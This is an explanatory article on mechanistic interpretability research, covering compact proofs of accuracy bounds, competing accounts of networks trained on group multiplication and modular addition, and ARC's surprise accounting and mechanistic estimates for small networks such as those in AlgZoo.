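An explanation can be used to write a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program that always returns 0 takes almost no computation, but its bound is useless. The exact accuracy can be found by running the network on every input, which takes a lot of computation. An explanation is better if it leads to a higher bound for the same amount of computation, or to the same bound for less. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity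 together.

The input 7, 31, 50, 20 shows how an explanation can reduce computation. Gross and colleagues use the fact that the head's output is an average weighted by attention to prove that the network handles this input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. The simpler inputs have the same largest number, 50, and the same last number, 20, but contain only one of 7 and 31. A program checking the network can therefore skip every input with four different numbers. Programs that need even less computation consider only two numbers at a time.

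| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Consider three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9% |

The bound falls because the program has to use the worst case for anything it doesn't examine, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Unlike in causal scrubbing, errors can't cancel out. The last row shows how much a crude assumption can lower the bound. If two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, a program that treats them separately may use 5 in one part and 60 in the other. The correction reduces this inconsistency and doubles the bound.

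The bounds also reflected how well the explanation fitted each network. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true. Gross and colleagues had trouble shortening the proof where they understood the network least. They knew that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do this, so the program still had to multiply out the matrices involved.

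#### When small errors add up

Suppose ten parts of a network each differ from their idealised description by 1, in a direction that varies unpredictably. Their total error will typically be about √10, or 3.2. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will usually be correct. But unless a proof can show that the errors don't all point the same way, it has to allow for a total error of 10, so it can't establish that the network is correct.

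Gross and colleagues found that, even with a single attention head, simplifying the product of several matrices caused only a small error, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst combination of errors made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. Deeper networks have more places for errors to combine, and they didn't test networks with MLP layers.

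### Groups, cosets and representations

Compact proofs are most useful when researchers disagree about how a network works, as they do about networks trained to combine the operations of a mathematical group.

A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. For example, there are six ways to rearrange three cards, counting the one that leaves them alone, and any two of these shuffles in a row have the same effect as one of the six. These six shuffles form the group S3, and the 120 shuffles of five cards form S5. The networks in the dispute take two shuffles as input and must output the single shuffle with the same effect.

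A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The two shuffles in S3 that keep the card in position 1 where it is form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same shuffle produces a coset, a set of the same size. For instance, the shuffles that send the card in position 1 to position 2 form one coset, and those that send it to position 3 form another.

A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. The trace of this matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the shuffle that changes nothing, 0 for each of the three swaps, and −1 for each of the two rotations that move every card.

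### Two explanations of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply representation matrices. In their account, a network with one hidden layer does the following:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its neurons multiply these to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score equal to the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c.

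If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ exactly undoes ab. The product is then the matrix for changing nothing, which has the largest trace.

Chughtai and colleagues' main example was a network trained on S5. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. They also found the entries of ρ(ab) among the neurons' activations. Removing the directions that held the larger of the two ρ(ab) matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) didn't change the loss.

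In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on the same task. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a representation that assigns each shuffle a single number, 1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. Instead, almost every neuron responded nearly the same way to all the shuffles in a coset.

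An example with three cards shows how a neuron could do this. If the first shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position k, and the second moves the card in position m to position 3, then the card that started in position 1 ends up in position 3 only if k = m. A neuron can test for a mismatch by adding −k from the first shuffle to m from the second. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and the card must end up somewhere other than position 3.

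The neuron's output is 0 if the sum is negative, so it can't distinguish that case from k = m. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect the negative case. With such neurons for every pair of starting and finishing positions, the network can rule out all the wrong answers.

This account led to the prediction that one neuron could detect every mismatch if the neurons used the absolute value of their input instead of turning negative values into 0. When Stander and colleagues made this change to trained networks, the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

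They also argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. For example, a network that counts the cosets two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with the traces.

### A third explanation

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the multiplication step as a black box. The coset account doesn't determine which value a neuron should assign to each coset. These values matter because a neuron that used 1 and 1.01 for two positions would barely distinguish them.

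The third account derives these values from geometry. The matrices for S3 permute the corners of the triangle. Wu and colleagues call any set of vectors that a group's matrices permute a ρ-set. For S5, one ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The values a neuron uses are the positions of these vectors along one line, and all the neurons in a circuit must use the same line.

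The three corners of the triangle are evenly spaced when viewed from a suitable side, so their values can be 1, 2 and 3. The circuit has nine neurons, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and each receives −k and m as before. An active neuron subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that makes its move, and adds half its activation to the score of every other answer.

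If neither input moves any card, the right answer is to change nothing. The neuron for moving a card from position 1 to position 3 has an activation of 2, the neurons for 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 have activations of 1, and the others are inactive. The table compares the resulting scores with the traces in the matrix account.

| Possible answer | Trace | Score from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (correct) | 2 | 2 |
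| Swap positions 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Either rotation of all three cards | −1 | −1 |

The two columns correlate at 0.89 over the six answers, although the nine neurons never multiply matrices. Logits that resemble traces are therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

Other inputs only change which neurons have the activations 2, 1 and 1. The right answer therefore always scores 2, and the best wrong answer always scores 0.5. Because of this symmetry, a program can verify an ideal circuit on all 36 inputs by running it on one.

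#### The test on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues turned their account into a program that computes a lower bound on a real network's accuracy:

1. The program receives the weights and a label for each neuron, which identifies its representation and ρ-set.
2. It builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly.
3. It runs the ideal network once to find how far the right answer leads the best wrong one.
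4. For each input, it works out how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal network's.
5. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wrong labels can't make the program overstate the accuracy. They produce an ideal network that differs too much from the real one, so the bound is low.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all nearly perfectly accurate. Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program took 0.75 seconds. The program's advantage grows with the size of the group, |G|. For a fixed number of neurons, the computation grows as |G|³ for checking every input and as |G|² for the program. S6, the group for six cards, is six times as large as S5, so switching to it would multiply the computation by 216 for the full check and by 36 for the program.

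The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but its average bound was only 50.4% because it proved nothing about many of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their account. In some of these, the neurons didn't all use the same line, and in others, the neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

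They also wrote a program based on the coset account. Its bound was 0% for every network.

#### What the proof settles

The proof is strong evidence that the third account describes the networks that have high bounds. The program never ran these networks on every input, so it could reach a high bound only if their weights were close to the structure in the account. The test also identified networks that the account doesn't explain, even though their accuracy didn't distinguish them from the others.

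A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no formal procedure exists for turning an explanation into a program, and that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset program may have been too strict. The coset account may therefore be true but incomplete. The third account includes part of it, since a neuron's response to one of its inputs fits a ρ-set only if the response has both the coset property and the property Chughtai and colleagues described.

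Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account can't describe, and they had effects in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. A successful proof, by contrast, is good evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

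The proof doesn't show that the third account is the only correct one, so the problem of identifiability remains. Another explanation could give an equally good bound with the same amount of computation. But an earlier finding that the proof didn't rely on also supports the account. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

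### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have had a similar dispute about modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks represent the numbers as points on circles, and the paper describes two ways to add the numbers.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between them and finds which line through the centre it lies on. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 and the point halfway between 1 and 5 both lie on the line through 3, and both sums are 6. The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

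Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm's answer less certain when a and b are far apart. The algorithm fails completely when a and b are opposite each other, because their halfway point is then the centre. For example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same halfway point but different sums. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

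This network had fixed attention. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. In a similar network with ordinary attention, the logit of the right answer depended much less on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead to different algorithms.

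Two papers from 2025, which share several authors, dispute this in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both kinds of network carry out a more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to one coset, and only one number is in both cosets. The networks do this less exactly, with each group of neurons favouring a set of nearby numbers on its own circle. The right answer is the one that all the groups favour. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets, and consider the findings about permutations consistent with this account.

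In that paper, the Clock and Pizza algorithms are different ways to carry out one general algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that Clock and Pizza networks also represent numbers in the same way. They examined one network of each kind from those Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that for a single circle, the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc in both, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

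This is good evidence that the label "Clock" was wrong for the step it was meant to describe. The two kinds of network still differ in how much their outputs depend on the distance between the inputs. Whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail an algorithm should include.

### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful way the parts of a network could interact, even if there is no reason to expect one. Similarly, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because the digits show no pattern, but nobody has proved it.

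ARC therefore proposes making a best estimate instead of proving a bound. The method is to assume there is no hidden structure until someone points it out, and then to revise the estimate. Researchers at ARC applied this to the same kind of network that Gross and colleagues had studied, and their estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. The disadvantage is that an estimate, unlike a proved lower bound, can be too high.

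#### Counting surprise

ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by how much surprise it leaves. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The calculation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts everything about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different, which penalises explanations that only list facts. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation.

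ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

- With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total is about 107.
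- The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. One half must always be true, so the final OR gate always outputs "true". Checking this costs 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so there was no further pattern to find. In general, ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of selection that went into producing it.

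Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that an AND gate was equally likely and that no other gate was possible. Different assumptions would give a different total, and there is no agreed way to choose among them.

#### Estimates without sampling

The simplest way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs, but this doesn't explain anything. ARC wants a mechanistic estimate, one that reasons from the network's structure. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC acknowledges that it has no precise definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

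The overview illustrates the rule with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose that 530 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. Sampling would give an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimate starts at 50%, because there is no apparent reason for an even or odd count to be more common. It is then corrected for the 1,000 numbers already checked, but their results are not used to predict the rest. Since there are more than a billion numbers, the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

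### Very small networks that are hard to explain

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. It defines an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss. ARC often estimates accuracy instead, because the two are closely related.

The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. The three main examples show how quickly the difficulty grows:

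| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | almost 100% | full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and in each region the difference between the network's two logits is a fixed multiple of one number minus a fixed multiple of the other. In four regions, comparing the two multiples is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, the multiples should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

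The facts ARC had to check add up to about 40 bits of surprise. This plausibly matches the amount of selection during training, so ARC considers the network fully understood. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. It is less certain that this is full understanding.

#### The network with 432 parameters

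Checking every region is not feasible for a network that reads ten numbers, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles and found five. One approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Another holds how much the most recent number raised the maximum. The other three compare the most recent number with maxima over different parts of the sequence.

ARC worked out a method for the task from these roles and used it to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the handmade network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. ARC also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions. It regards its explanation as incomplete because the explanation doesn't lead to a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

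ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates this accuracy as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is a high standard because sampling is already precise. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs has a typical error of only 0.7 percentage points. ARC said that matching sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

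Several readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One described four of its neurons as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' activations, but the reader had not examined ten other neurons and only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

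Martin Keane divided the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases. He found that the network was always right when every number except the largest two was set to zero, and that ablating almost any neuron sharply reduced its accuracy. Further analysis suggested that the network records position as a rotation of its internal state, with a correction for whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Someone then asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then gave a method for predicting the network's final state given which neurons are active at each step, but wasn't sure it met the challenge.

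ARC has had more success with networks that have random weights. Its 2026 overview reports an algorithm that estimates an MLP's mean output more efficiently than sampling does, on average over random weights. The algorithm tracks how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Training adds structure that such an algorithm doesn't account for, so someone has to find that structure and supply it as advice. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

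### Whether a good bound needs roles

One objection to all of these methods is that a bound or estimate can be good without showing what any component does. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound but explains nothing. Counting the amount of computation deals with this case, but a short calculation might still use regularities in the weights that nobody can describe as roles. ARC's account of the 10-parameter network comes close to this, because it derives the error rate from the signs and sizes of weights without giving either neuron a role such as "remembers the larger number". ARC also accepts a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation leaves less surprise.

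ARC accepts this consequence and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". It hopes to estimate how often a powerful AI system would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to appear in any sample. An estimate could do this without being readable. But someone who wants to change a particular behaviour, or predict it on a different kind of input, would still need to know which components produce it.

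A bound can test roles if the calculation depends on them. In Wu and colleagues' program, each neuron's label determines its place in the ideal network, so a wrong label usually makes the bound worse. But the program tests only the mathematical content of the label. Calling a neuron a "mismatch detector" or a "coset neuron" does not change the bound if both names stand for the same weights.

The bound also applies to the whole set of labels at once, so a few correct roles could produce the same result as none. ARC's descriptions of five neurons in the 432-parameter network may well be correct, but they gave no useful estimate because the other eleven neurons were unexplained. Interventions on individual components are more informative for partial explanations, which are all that anyone has for large language models.

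A lower bound on accuracy can show that a network is right at least 95% of the time, but not which wrong answers it gives or why. Gross and colleagues note that their method works for any precisely defined measure of performance. A researcher could use it to bound how often a network makes the specific errors an explanation predicts, which would test the learned algorithm where it differs from the intended one.
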